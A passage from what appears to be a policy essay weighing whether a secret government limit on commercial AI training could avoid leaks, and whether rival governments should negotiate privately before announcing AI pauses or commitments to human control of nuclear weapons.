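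Governments have kept larger secrets. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* notes that nearly 129,000 people worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak and that the FBI investigated them all, yet it still regards people as the part of any secure project most likely to leak. Most of those workers could do their jobs without knowing they were helping to build an atomic bomb, but an AI engineer whose company cancelled the work planned for thousands of expensive chips would soon start asking questions. RAND observes that technical insights can escape from AI companies through conversations and visible computer screens, and news of a cancelled training run presumably could too.

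Companies also have their own interests. Investors who had paid for the chips would want to know why the next model was late, and giving them a false explanation might be illegal. An executive who thought the pause would ruin the company could try to end it by telling a journalist. Each company would also want proof that its domestic competitors had received the same instruction, so the government would have to tell each company about the others.

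A high limit would make a leak less likely if only one or two companies could exceed it. With nine officials and ten people at each of two companies, the chance of a leak in the illustration falls to 25 per cent. A short promise would also reduce the risk. Foreign spying might make the promise easier to check. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that outsiders could steal or monitor models in leading American data centres. But a government could hardly rely on such spying while also trying to improve the companies' security.

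A secret limit on commercial training therefore looks workable for a few weeks or months, but not for a year. A promise about nuclear launch or cyberattacks would be easier to keep secret, because it would mostly bind officials who are used to secrecy.

### Whether to talk first and announce later

Two governments could avoid some of these drawbacks by negotiating privately and then making matching public declarations, as Johnson and Khrushchev did in 1964. Neither leader would then have to announce a pause alone. Companies would have to keep the plan secret for months rather than a year. In the illustration with 59 people, the chance of a leak would be 14 per cent over three months of talks, compared with 45 per cent over a year.

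Patell and Guest regard private assurances as cheap talk but value diplomacy as a way to negotiate and monitor stronger commitments. Further meetings would also give each side new evidence of whether the other's intentions had changed. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* recommends a similar combination for nuclear weapons, pairing technical talks about automated safeguards with a formal commitment to human control.

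The strongest reason to announce first is that waiting for agreement gives the rival a veto. The rival might demand chips in return for a matching declaration, even from a government that would have paused anyway. Pausing alone would also be better evidence of a government's intentions, because it is riskier to pause without knowing whether the rival will follow. The history of the nuclear promise gives this view some support. The United States, Britain and France publicly committed to human control of nuclear weapons in 2022, and Xi affirmed the principle with Biden two years later, six months after the American appeal described in The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*.

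That history does not show that the earlier declarations persuaded Xi, who may have agreed because the promise required little sacrifice. A pause in training would require much more sacrifice, and a country that announced one alone could lose its lead if nobody followed. Talking first therefore seems better for a limit on training, while a state can safely declare on its own that it will keep humans in control of its nuclear weapons.

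Even if the two governments negotiated privately, legislators and allies might reject an agreement they had no part in making. The governments could also publish different texts, as they did in September 2026 when they gave their AI dialogue different names. They could reduce this risk by agreeing on the exact wording in both languages, including what would count as a breach and when the promise would expire.

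A rival could also prolong the talks while continuing to train. If the other government had quietly slowed its programme as a gesture of good faith, each month of talks would put it further behind. That government could protect itself by setting a deadline and pausing only after both sides had announced a pause. But the rival would then have no early evidence of that government's sincerity, and both sides would have a reason to finish their largest training runs before the deadline.
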